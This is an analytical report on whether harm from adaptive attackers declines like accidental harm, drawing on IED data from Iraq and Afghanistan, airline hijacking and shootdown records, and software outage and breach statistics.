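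The race in Iraq ended when bombing attempts fell. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reports that IED attacks peaked in 2006–2007 and that about half of all bombs were being found before they exploded. Thomas Metz, Meigs's successor, gave particular credit to the Sons of Iraq, local groups who told soldiers where bombs lay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JIEDDO Winning "Strategic" IED Fight* reports that IEDs killed only two members of the coalition force in Iraq one later October, the fewest in any month since the war began. Metz also credited better technology and operations against the networks that funded, built and planted the bombs. The Pentagon office had already raised the share of its budget for such operations from 13% to 31% in a year. The decline is consistent with the claim that harm stays up where attackers adapt, because that claim concerns attackers who keep trying.

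### The intervals between fatal attacks

The best-known attempt to find a Red Queen race in attack data is by Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, which led to an article in *Science* that July. The Pentagon's anti-IED office helped to fund the work. The data came from iCasualties, a public website that listed coalition deaths, and ran from 2001 in Afghanistan and 2003 in Iraq to the summer of 2010. Johnson and colleagues marked each "fatal day" in each province, meaning a day on which hostile action killed at least one member of the coalition forces, and fitted the gaps between those days to

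$$\tau_n = \tau_1 n^{-b}$$

Here τ₁ is the gap between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the nth gap, and b controls how quickly the gaps shrink. This is the learning-curve formula again, except that the attackers are gaining experience and the time between fatal days replaces cost. If the first gap is 100 days, later gaps are as follows.

| b | 1st gap | 4th gap | 16th gap | 100th gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
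| 1 | 100 days | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100 days | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 100 days | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |

A positive b means that fatal days come increasingly often, zero means a steady pace, and a negative b means that they become rarer. In Afghanistan, the fitted values were scattered around 0.5, so the insurgents were gaining ground and the two sides were not staying level. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days shortened at first, then lengthened from around the time of the American troop surge, which gives a negative b if the count restarts there.

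Johnson and colleagues also found that b rose with the first gap, and that a straight line fitted the relationship well (R² = 0.9):

$$b = 0.91 \log_{10} \tau_1 - 1.25$$

A province with a first gap of 100 days would have b = 0.57, so the next gaps would be about 67 and 53 days. Putting the line into the formula for τₙ shows that every province reaches a gap of about 24 days at about its 12th or 13th fatal day, whatever its first gap, so provinces with longer first gaps sped up more. Some of this pattern could come from the fitting itself. Each province's b and τ₁ are the slope and starting height of one fitted line, and an error that makes that province's line too steep usually makes it start too high.

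The proposed explanation is a race between the insurgents, whom Johnson and colleagues call the Red Queen, and the military, the Blue King. R is the size of the insurgents' lead, and fatal days happen at a rate proportional to it. At each fatal day the lead moves one step up or down with equal probability. After n steps, its typical distance from the start is √n, so the gaps between fatal days shrink as n^(−0.5), which means b is 0.5. If the military never responded, the lead would grow at every step and b would be 1. If it countered every advance, the lead and b would both stay near zero. If it pulled ahead, the province would be peaceful, which would explain why about half of all provinces had too few fatal days to fit.

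This account of the 0.5 is elegant but hard to test, because it allows b to be anything from zero to above one and nobody observes R directly. The timing curve may also arise without a race. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) found power-law patterns in the timing of drone strikes, although people on the ground had no air defences and could do little to stop them. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that the gaps between attacks shorten over the first half of the run-up to a very deadly attack and lengthen over the second, which a single power law cannot reproduce.

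The main rival explanation is recruitment. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), later revised to answer Johnson's study, Clauset and Gleditsch examined 910 organisations active between 1968 and 2008. The median gap between attacks fell from 124 days after a group's first attack to 35 days by the 12th and 21 days by the 25th, which gives an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.1. Clauset and Gleditsch propose that each attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks as fast as the old ones, so a growing group strikes more often even if no cell improves. In 10,000 simulated groups, this process made the gap shrink in proportion to 1/n. Experienced groups' attacks were no deadlier than beginners'. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, and deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 attacks killed 5.1, so in the harm equation A had grown and d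 had not.

Clauset and Gleditsch also found that larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks, using experts' rough estimates of maximum size for 80 groups. That supports their account but does not show that each group grew before its attacks sped up. Johnson (2011), in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, replied that nobody has reliable numbers of insurgents for individual provinces, and that size alone cannot set the pace, because no soldiers die where none go on patrol. He also denied that the model depends on insurgents learning, although he had explained the model in WYSO's *Math can predict insurgent attacks physicist says* (2011) by saying that insurgents "get better" with practice, as medical students do at surgery.

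Political scientists objected to the data. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) points out that the study covered about 1,200 fatal IED attacks in Iraq, where soldiers found or set off some 86,000 devices, and 440 in Afghanistan, where they found or set off at least 21,000. The study also left out the civilians whom both sides were trying to win over, and tested rival explanations mostly against a list of events from Wikipedia. The missing devices matter most for a Red Queen race because fatal days measure only A × s, which cannot show whether insurgents were getting better at killing or planting more bombs.

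### What a flat line can mean

In Johnson's theory, a b of zero means that the military is matching every advance. The gaps would also stay level if insurgents repeated one method for years and the military never changed its response. In the harm equation, offsetting changes (0.8 × 1.25) give the same result as no change (1 × 1). Flat software losses are ambiguous in the same way, and more so if nobody knows how much software use has grown.

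Three further kinds of data help to tell a balanced race from a contest in which nobody is learning.

| | Balanced race | Nobody learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on defence | High or rising | Low, or spent on the same things |
| Life of an attack method | Short | Long |
| Attacker effort per success | Often rising | Steady |

Spending is the easiest evidence of a Red Queen race to find, but also the weakest. Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007) reports that by July 2007 the Pentagon's anti-IED office had received about $6 billion and the White House had asked for $4.5 billion more. This shows that the government was trying to counter IEDs, but money can go to measures that do not work.

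Changes in attackers' methods are better evidence of a Red Queen race than flat losses, because attackers have little reason to abandon a method that still works. Meigs said in 2006 that insurgents in Iraq changed their preferred triggers every six to nine months. Dug Song complained of organisations that suffer the same breach again and again. They are in a different situation, even if their losses are just as flat. *Recurrent Issues and Themes* lists how long an attacker's tactic lasts among the questions that the Harvard workshop left to later research, and warns that there may be nowhere outside the contest from which to measure it.

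Attackers' effort per success comes closest to measuring the defenders' progress. In Iraq it rose at least fourfold while casualties stayed level, so the defences were working and the attackers were compensating. But the effort has to be compared with what attackers can afford. Meigs said that a young unemployed man could earn $300 by planting a bomb and filming it. At six bombs per casualty, that comes to $1,800, not counting the explosives, which were plentiful because Saddam Hussein had stored millions of tons of ammunition around the country. The sixfold increase did not stop the attacks because the cost was still so low.

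Attackers can also compensate by improving their methods, in which case each success takes the same number of attempts but each attempt takes more skill. If someone has kept the old tools, researchers can test for this directly by trying last year's attacks on this year's defences. In a balanced race, the old attacks fail, while this year's attacks succeed about as often as last year's did when they were new. If neither side has learned anything, the old attacks still work.

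## Has aviation learned as well against attackers as against accidents?

Airlines have faced both accidents and attackers throughout the jet age, so we can compare their progress against each within one industry. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen for decades. It is harder to tell whether attacks per flight have also fallen, because the best-known accident statistics exclude them.

### What the accident statistics exclude

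Boeing does not count sabotage, hijacking, terrorism or military action as accidents, so attacks on airliners do not raise its accident rate. Boeing lists this exclusion among the ways its definitions differ from those of the NTSB and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. It also leaves out missing aircraft and crashes whose cause investigators have not determined.

Boeing counts 1,115 deaths on board in 2016–2025, but the total would be 41% higher if it included three events that Boeing excludes. One is Air India Flight 171, an undetermined case with 241 deaths on board. In the other two, 214 people died when missiles hit a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020 and, apparently, an Azerbaijani one in 2024. Undetermined cases can also enter the count years later. Boeing now includes EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed in 2016, because the international group that classifies accidents recently changed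 its category from "unknown" to fire.

IATA appears to leave out shootdowns too, although its definition of an accident has no clause about hostile acts. It gives a fatality risk of zero in 2024 for airlines from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries that includes Azerbaijan, even though the Azerbaijani airliner crashed that December, killing 38 people.

Barnett's risk of death per boarding includes deliberate attacks, so the long decline does not come from leaving attacks out of the statistics. But accidents dominate his figure in most years, so it could keep falling even if attackers were becoming more successful. To find out whether they were, one has to compile the excluded attacks from other records.

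### Hijackings since 1968

Hijackings are the best-documented attacks on airlines. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 worldwide from 1968 to 1972, after decades with never more than ten a year. Those 305 hijackings killed 46 people in all. Hijackers then typically wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 3 Worldwide Civil Aviation Hijackings* (2011) gives yearly counts from 1970 to 2001. American airlines had 25 hijackings in 1970, 25 in 1971, 26 in 1972 and two in 1973, when the United States began screening every passenger.

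| Period | US-registered aircraft, hijackings per year | Foreign-registered aircraft, hijackings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1972 | 25.3 | 36.3 |
| 1973–1977 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| 1978–1983 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 1984–1991 | 2.3 | 17.4 |
| 1992–2000 | 0 | 15.4 |

American hijackings came back, with 21 in 1980, and then died out. Foreign hijackings halved in the early 1970s and stayed at about that lower level for 28 years. Our World in Data reports very few anywhere since the attacks of September 2001. Its counts come from another database and differ somewhat from the bureau's. For 2001, for example, it lists 11 hijackings and the bureau lists seven.

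The bureau does not give the number of flights, but flying grew throughout. Boeing counts 33.1 million departures in 2025, more than twice the annual average since 1959. A steady number of foreign hijackings therefore means a falling risk per flight. Barnett's risk of death per boarding dropped by 72% between 1978–1987 and 1998–2007, and foreign hijackings per flight would have fallen as fast only if flights had roughly tripled over a similar span. On U.S. airlines, hijacking declined much faster than accidents did, but in two sudden drops with a rebound between them.

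### Did screening cause the drop?

From 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage electronically for weapons. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes considered whether hijacking had been a fad that was about to end anyway. Other countries had seen a similar surge and decline, which would fit a worldwide fad.

Landes used foreign hijackings to measure the strength of the fad, and the chance of arrest, the chance of prison and the length of sentences to measure deterrence. The authorities caught only 15% of American hijackers within a year in 1968, 60% in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976. He estimated that an 80% chance of arrest throughout 1968–1972, instead of the actual average of 45%, would have prevented 68 to 78 of the 124 hijackings, while halving the fad would have prevented only 19 to 23. American deterrence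 also had no significant effect on hijackings abroad, as one would expect if it worked by frightening American hijackers. Foreign hijackings are an imperfect measure of the fad, however, because other countries tightened security at about the same time.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, looked at the whole world. They collected 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and had enough detail to analyse 826 of those before 1986. For each attempt, they measured the number of days until the next one, and estimated how new policies changed the hazard, the chance that another attempt would follow on any given day. Their coefficients for the measures of early 1973 translate into these changes:

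| Type of hijacking | Change in hazard | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −61% | Yes |
| Flights from US airports | −80% | Yes |
| Flights from elsewhere | −48% | Yes |
| Not terrorist | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | −47% | No |

The remaining attempts also failed more often. On flights from American airports, the estimated chance of success fell from 30% to 5%. In the harm equation, both the number of attempts (A) and the share that succeeded (s) fell.

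The fall in hijackings cannot be credited to metal detectors alone. Within about a month of introducing them, the United States also stationed police at passenger checkpoints and signed an agreement with Cuba under which each country would return hijackers or put them on trial, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat the three measures as one. An earlier rule, from January 1972, required airlines to screen passengers more tightly but let them choose the method. It did not reduce hijackings from American airports.

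Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. Their evidence for this is weak. The estimate for terrorists is based on 123 attempts and is consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a small rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (z = 0.78).

### Hijackers who adapted and hijackers who gave up

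The rebound in American hijackings around 1980 looks like the work of adaptive attackers. The metal detectors introduced in 1973 worked for about five years before hijackings rose substantially. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes how hijackers, many of them seeking asylum in Cuba, got around the detectors with plastic guns or bottles of supposedly flammable liquid that they threatened to ignite. This evidence of adaptation is independent of the number of hijackings, which a fair test of the attacker claim requires.

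Hijackings that relied on a parachute escape stopped for good. In November 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 and parachuted out of an airliner. Nobody has found him. According to Landes, 17 others tried to copy him. Three died, the authorities caught the rest, and the attempts had stopped by the end of 1972. All the jumps were from Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and a modification to the rear door stopped it from opening in flight. That removed the method altogether, much as a compiler can remove a whole class of software flaws.

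It is less clear why American hijackings fell again after 1983, and Dugan and colleagues' detailed data stop in 1985. Even so, the fall is awkward for the attacker claim. Foreign airlines still had about 18 hijackings a year in the 1990s, so people elsewhere had evidently not lost interest in hijacking.

### Where the attackers went

A hijacker blocked at airports can also attack something else, a response called displacement. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for it in quarterly counts of transnational terrorism, meaning attacks that involve people or institutions from more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, then estimated how much each series shifted when a new policy took effect. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats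 fell, while kidnappings, sieges with hostages and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges in the long run but more assassinations.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find the switch from hijacking to kidnapping clearest in the three years after January 1973. They argue that the two methods are substitutes, since both attract publicity and both let terrorists demand ransom or the release of prisoners. Kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the switch may have increased casualties. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's estimate as a one-for-one exchange, in which the detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents.

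Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, reviewed more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations of a counterterrorism programme. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports their combined result for the five studies of airport security. Tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Each change was statistically significant, but the combined effect was not.

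This is the best evidence of displacement in aviation, but it has limits. The combined effect was not significant, but that does not prove that gains and losses cancelled out, since five studies could easily miss a modest net gain. No country went without the new measures to serve as a comparison, so kidnappings may have been rising in the mid-1970s for other reasons. All five studies also predate the security measures that followed September 2001.

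The displacement studies also fit poorly with the finding that screening mainly stopped ordinary hijackers. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's definition of transnational terrorism includes forcing an American domestic flight to Cuba to seek asylum. Someone who wanted to reach Havana had little reason to turn to assassination when screening made hijacking harder. If asylum seekers and extortionists account for much of the drop in hijackings, different people must have carried out many of the additional kidnappings and assassinations, and a one-for-one exchange would be partly a coincidence. Committed terrorists are the most likely to have switched, but Dugan and colleagues could not establish that their hijackings fell.

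### September 2001, bombs and pilots

The number of hijackings is a poor measure of the harm they do. The 305 hijackings of 1968–1972 killed one person for every six or seven attempts. In 2001, 11 hijackings killed 2,996 people, or about 270 per attempt, nearly all of them in the four hijackings of September 11. In the harm equation, the number of attempts (A) had fallen a long way, but the damage per success (d) had risen more than a thousandfold.

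The old defences against hijacking were based on the assumption that the hijacker wanted something. Dugan and colleagues mention a long-standing American policy of not physically resisting hijackers who demanded to go to Cuba, because resistance seemed more likely to get people killed. That was reasonable when the hijacker wanted to land alive. The Federal Aviation Administration made the same assumption when it counted a hijacking as successful if the hijackers took control, reached their destination and escaped immediate death or arrest, a definition under which all four hijackings of 11 September 2001 failed.

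Other attackers did not need to take over the aircraft. Metal detectors at the gate could not stop bombs in checked baggage, which destroyed Air India Flight 182 in 1985 and Pan Am Flight 103, over Lockerbie, in 1988, killing 599 people in all. After 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, used one to lock out his captain and flew the airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps. He had hidden his mental health problems from his airline, which, like all airlines, regularly assessed its pilots.

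CBS News' *Accidental airplane deaths decline, but deliberate crashes go up* reports a tally by the industry data company Flightglobal in which deliberate acts killed more than twice as many people as accidents did in 2015. Eight fatal accidents, about one for every 5 million flights, killed 161 people. The two deliberate acts, the Germanwings crash and the bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt, killed 374. Such acts occurred about once for every 20 million flights, a quarter of the accident rate.

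Flightglobal also counted more deaths from deliberate acts than from accidents in 2014, 537 to 436, but the first figure includes the 239 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which vanished. Many experts suspect one of its pilots, though nobody knows what happened. Without that flight, the count of deliberate deaths falls to 298, below the count for accidents. The two years were also unusual. From 2016 to 2025, accidents on the jets that Boeing covers killed about five times as many people as the two shootdowns did.

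### Shootdowns

Most of the 298 people who remain in the 2014 count were passengers on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made missile brought down over eastern Ukraine. *Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer Of Fliers* (Michaels and Katz, 2024) reports that shootdowns had killed more than 500 people since 2014, if the Azerbaijani crash was one, far more than any other cause of airline deaths. Preliminary results from Azerbaijan's investigation of that crash pointed to a Russian anti-aircraft missile. Nobody died in a shootdown of a scheduled passenger flight in the ten years before 2014.

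Three major shootdowns are too few to establish a trend. If each were equally likely to happen before or after the start of 2014, all three would fall in the later period about one time in eight. Shootdowns are also extremely rare, at about one for every 125 million flights, based on three in 11 years and IATA's recent average of 34.5 million flights a year.

A mistaken shootdown fits neither category, accident or attack. The people who launch the missile mean to destroy an aircraft, whereas nobody intends an engine failure. But if they mistake an airliner for a military target, nobody intended the resulting harm, which is how this report defines an accident. Michaels and Katz call the shootdowns accidental, Flightglobal counted Flight 17 among the deliberate acts, and Boeing excludes military action whatever the missile crew intended.

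For a forecast, how the threat responds to a defence matters more. A missile crew that mistakes an airliner for an enemy is not trying to defeat the airline's precautions and will not follow it to a safer route. Avoiding war zones should therefore keep working, as avoiding thunderstorms does. But the danger comes and goes with wars, and experience does little to protect airlines if a government leaves dangerous airspace open. IATA says states must share information about risks and close airspace they cannot make safe.

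### Interference with satellite navigation

Warfare probably also explains much of a newer problem, interference with the satellite signals that aircraft use to find their position. Jamming drowns out these signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. In IATA's incident database, reports of jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, and reports of spoofing rose 193%. Flights increased by only 2% between 2024 and 2025, so extra traffic can explain little of this, although airlines may also have become better at reporting interference.

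These figures count incidents rather than harm. IATA describes the interference as deliberate but says that backup systems help flights to operate safely. The senders may be trying to confuse drones and missiles and affecting airliners by accident, much as in a mistaken shootdown. Unlike in a shootdown, though, the senders can adapt to what navigators do. Spoofing, which sends a false signal, has grown faster than jamming, which blocks the real one, and is harder for a crew to notice. The senders may have changed methods in response to better equipment, or more armies may simply own spoofing devices now.

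### What remains of the two claims

The claim about accidents largely holds up. It concerns harm from nature, chance and honest error, so it should be tested on data that exclude hostile acts, and Boeing's series, which excludes them, falls. Counting Air India Flight 171 as an accident would add many deaths but raise the number of fatal accidents in 2016–2025 only from 31 to 32. Better aircraft design is a plausible reason for the fall. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, told CBS News that designers use the lessons of crash investigations in each new generation of airliner, and that the first jets had a higher accident rate than later ones.

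The attacker claim does worse. If it were right, harm per unit of exposure would not fall for long where attackers adapt, as hijackers certainly did. Yet hijackings per flight are far below their 1970 level, and American airlines went nine years without one while hijackers were still active abroad. September 2001 is a reason not to read too much into quiet years, but hijackings have remained rare in the two decades since. Goglia said that terrorists had been "probing nonstop" over that time. If so, they kept trying and mostly failed, but that is one expert's impression, and nobody has published a count of failed plots to compare it with.

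The claim holds up better if it covers all the harm attackers do, inside and outside aviation. Airport security made flights safer, but some terrorists probably turned to kidnapping and assassination instead. Deaths from attacks on airliners are also too concentrated in a few events to show a steady decline like the one for accidents.

Aviation also had advantages that many defenders lack. Every passenger must pass a checkpoint before boarding, and governments can order all airlines to change their procedures. Above all, hijackers had to be there in person. After 1972, American hijackers could expect arrest, and those imprisoned in 1972–1974 received sentences averaging almost 30 years. An attacker who can fail only once has little chance to learn from the failure. The attacker claim is more plausible where a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker and the same person can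 try again the next day.

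## Have software's accidental failures declined while attacks have not?

Accidental failures of the data centres that run most large computer services have become rarer since 2020. Records of attacks show no clear decline, but they are much poorer, and many don't account for how much people use computers. If attackers do wear down defences, the effect should show in software, because an attacker loses so little when an attack over the internet fails.

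### Outages

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asks their operators every year whether they have had an outage with some impact in the past three years. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report the answers since 2020. If outages strike at a steady rate of λ a year, the share of operators with at least one in three years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-3\lambda}$$

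and solving for λ turns each answer into a yearly rate.

| Survey | Operators with an outage in three years | Implied outages per operator per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 2022 | 60% | 0.31 |
| 2023 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 53% | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.23 |

The implied rate halved in five years, a fall of about 12% a year, compared with 7% for the risk of death in air travel. The estimate is rough because the respondents change from year to year and the calculation assumes that every operator is equally prone to outages. The decline has also slowed, from about a third in the first two years to about a quarter in the next three.

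In 2025, 73% of the operators who had one of these outages rated their worst as negligible or minimal. The share who rated it serious or severe was 9% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Each time, about 5% of all operators had suffered a serious or severe outage in the previous three years, so the most serious accidents have not become rarer lately.

The survey is also only partly about software, since power failures caused 45% of the worst outages in 2025. A second Uptime survey covers failures of computer services from any cause, including software. Nearly one in five of its respondents reported no outage in three years, nine percentage points more than in 2024.

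Attacks seem to have increased. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2025* (2025) describes a fourth year of falling outage frequency alongside a rise in cyber security incidents. The attacker explanation predicts this contrast, and one organisation reported both trends. But Donnellan and colleagues note that outages linked to information security now include faulty settings and disruptions from installing security fixes, which are accidents. Only 96 operators answered the question about causes in 2025, so a few cases can change a category's share by several percentage points.

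The worst recent software failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and stopped flights, hospital appointments and payments. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Attackers contributed indirectly. CrowdStrike sends out such updates quickly and widely because attackers keep changing their methods, and the faulty one was meant to detect a new kind of attack. Because such defences must change every day, they get less testing than defences that can stay the same for years.

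Large accidents remain common. Donnellan and colleagues list ten outages of the most severe kind in 2025, of which seven were accidents and only three were attacks. The accidents included failures at Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, and a battery fire that destroyed hundreds of terabytes of South Korean government data. All three attacks used ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar cost an estimated £1.9 billion and the one on the retailer Marks & Spencer £300 million.

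### Breaches caused by mistakes

The telecoms company Verizon counts an incident as a data breach if information is confirmed to have reached someone who should not have it. Some breaches therefore involve no attacker, as when an employee sends a file to the wrong person. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. This decline may reflect learning, but the share of errors would also fall if other breaches increased. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number of breaches in the data nearly doubled between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

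| Edition | Breaches in the data | Share due to error | Implied breaches due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 10,600 | 25% | 2,650 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12% | 1,460 |
| 2026 | more than 22,000 | 8% | about 1,800 |

The number of breaches due to error rose by almost a quarter between the last two editions of Verizon's DBIR, while their share of all breaches fell by a third. Neither change is strong evidence of how careful people were. The full *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that Verizon gained new contributors and collected far more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Attacks took a larger share partly because of this added data.

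A longer comparison has the same weakness. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) reports that two decades ago 45% of breaches came from lost or stolen devices and only 10% from hacked systems, whereas most now come from malicious activity. Encryption plausibly explains part of the change, since a thief cannot read an encrypted laptop. But companies also moved their data from laptops to servers that anyone on the internet can try to break into, which created more opportunities for attack.

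### What the attack counts measure

The best long series on attacks is the British government's yearly survey of businesses. It gives the share of sampled firms that identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months, not the total number of attacks.

| Edition | Businesses that identified a breach or attack |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 46% |
| 2018 | 43% |
| 2019 | 32% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2021 | 39% |
| 2022 | 39% |
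| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 (new wording) | 50% |
| 2025 | 43% |
| 2026 | 43% |

The share of UK businesses reporting a cyber breach or attack shows no trend from 2017 to 2023, only swings of up to 14 points. The government changed the question for the 2024 edition, so the jump to 50% is weak evidence of a rise. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) calls the later drop from 50% to 43% significant, but the figure then stayed at 43%.

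The swings may come from how closely firms monitor for attacks. DCMS, the culture department, which then ran the survey, found in 2022 that firms with better security identified more attacks. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* (2023) suggested that the fall to 32% might reflect smaller firms doing less monitoring because money was tight. A firm that stopped checking its systems would appear safer even if it was attacked just as often.

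The question also covers accidental breaches and failed attempts, and 51% of the businesses that answered yes in the latest edition had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites. DSIT's narrower count of businesses that were victims of a cyber crime went from 22% to 20% to 19% over the three latest editions. Excluding phishing, it was 3%, 4% and 3%. Ransomware hit 1% of businesses, down from 3% in each of the previous two years. If anything, these figures suggest that attacks have eased slightly for the typical British firm.

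Counts of vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could use, look more alarming, but they depend on how much people search as well as on how many flaws exist. The public CVE catalogue, which gives each vulnerability a number, grew by about 29,000 entries in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. Suppose a program has 10,000 undiscovered flaws and searchers find 1% of them, or 100, in a year. If they work twice as hard the next year, they find about 198, even though the program has fewer flaws than before and is safer once its makers have repaired the ones found. The count also depends on the rules for numbering. In 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began issuing CVE numbers themselves, and they give one to almost any repair that could affect security.

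Few of these flaws ever hurt anyone. The American cyber security agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA added just under 190 in both 2023 and 2024, while the number of new entries in the CVE catalogue rose by more than a third. It added about 245 in 2025. Verizon counted 1,526 entries on the list in February 2026. Known exploitation rose in 2025, but one year is weak evidence of a trend, and the list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

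The remaining term in the harm equation is the loss per breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average at a record $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. DSIT finds that the typical British business estimated the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and that 95% estimated it at £4,000 or less. The figures differ partly because IBM's covers organisations that lost data, while the British survey includes firms that only received a scam email, and partly because losses are so uneven. The attack on Jaguar alone cost as much as 475,000 breaches at £4,000 each.

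### Heavy tails and the size of the internet

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches in a public list of American breaches over the previous decade. They modelled negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, separately from malicious ones. The logarithm of a breach's size followed a bell curve, which means that most breaches are small and a very few are enormous. In such data a record-breaking year can occur without a worsening trend, because the largest breach on the list tends to grow as the list gets longer.

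Later counts do rise. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, recorded 780 breaches in 2015 and 3,158 "data compromises" in 2024, a fourfold increase. Its later totals include data that companies left exposed as well as stolen data, and laws requiring companies to disclose breaches became stricter. Part of the increase therefore comes from broader counting and more disclosure, but nobody knows how much.

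None of these totals accounts for growth in computer use. In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015), Eric Jardine argued that counting cybercrimes without adjusting for the size of the internet is as misleading as counting murders without adjusting for population. He divided figures on attacks, vulnerabilities and costs by measures of the internet's size, such as the number of users and the volume of activity. After this adjustment, some measures that had been getting worse in absolute terms were improving, others were getting worse more slowly, and those already improving were doing so faster.

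Uptime counted 118 outages in the news in 2020 and 122 in 2025, and its count stayed between 109 and 122 throughout, while the outage rate per operator halved. The count alone would suggest that data centres had not become more reliable. Software's record of attacks consists mostly of raw counts like this, so some of the contrast with aviation must come from using counts instead of rates.

Jardine's method has weaknesses, though. His figures on attacks came largely from security companies, whose counts depend on how many customers they have. The right denominator is also unclear. Internet traffic grows when people watch more video, which doesn't give thieves more to steal, and the number of users has grown far more slowly than the share of their lives they conduct online.

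The choice of denominator can reverse the answer within a single set of data. Verizon tracked known exploited vulnerabilities on the computers of a roughly constant number of organisations. In 2022, about 31 million of 69 million instances (45%) were still open four weeks after detection, compared with 184 million of 527 million (35%) in 2025. Defenders left a smaller share of instances open, but the number open per organisation rose about sixfold.

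A falling rate may also have nothing to do with learning. Suppose 1,000 criminals can each rob ten people a year and the number of people online doubles. The risk per person halves even if nobody's defences improve. Adding flights does not dilute the risk of accidents in this way, because an engine fault on one aircraft does not make faults on others less likely. A decline due to dilution would still contradict the attacker claim, which concerns harm per unit of exposure. But a forecaster could not rely on it to continue, because it would end as soon as software let each criminal rob a hundred people.

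### Old attacks that still work

How long an attack method keeps working helps to distinguish a balanced race between attackers and defenders from a contest in which nobody learns. Verizon looked at 991 vulnerabilities on CISA's list that showed some exploitation in the past year. Attackers targeted nearly half of them almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and 80% of that group had entered the CVE catalogue before 2024. Most defenders had had about two years to install the patch.

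Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, uses cases like these to argue for a rival explanation, that most breaches are preventable repeats of earlier failures. Attackers stole the data of more than 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that already had a patch. Equifax said one employee had forgotten to install it. The shipping company Maersk lost $200–300 million in 2017 because malicious software that entered through its Kyiv office could spread to the rest of the company. Security experts had recommended dividing networks into separate parts ever since the 1988 internet worm.

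Fiebig compares this with aviation before 1960. That year two airliners collided over Brooklyn in conditions much like those of a collision four years earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration then investigated in public, derived rules from what it found and forced airlines to follow them. Fiebig credits this method with much of the later improvement. He argues that software has a poor record because nobody makes companies learn from their failures. Their customers are often not the people whose data they lose, and share prices tend to recover after a breach. His account does not explain aviation's progress before 1960 or software's steadily falling rate of outages, which operators achieved without such a regime. But it does explain why old security holes stay open, which the presence of adaptive attackers does not.

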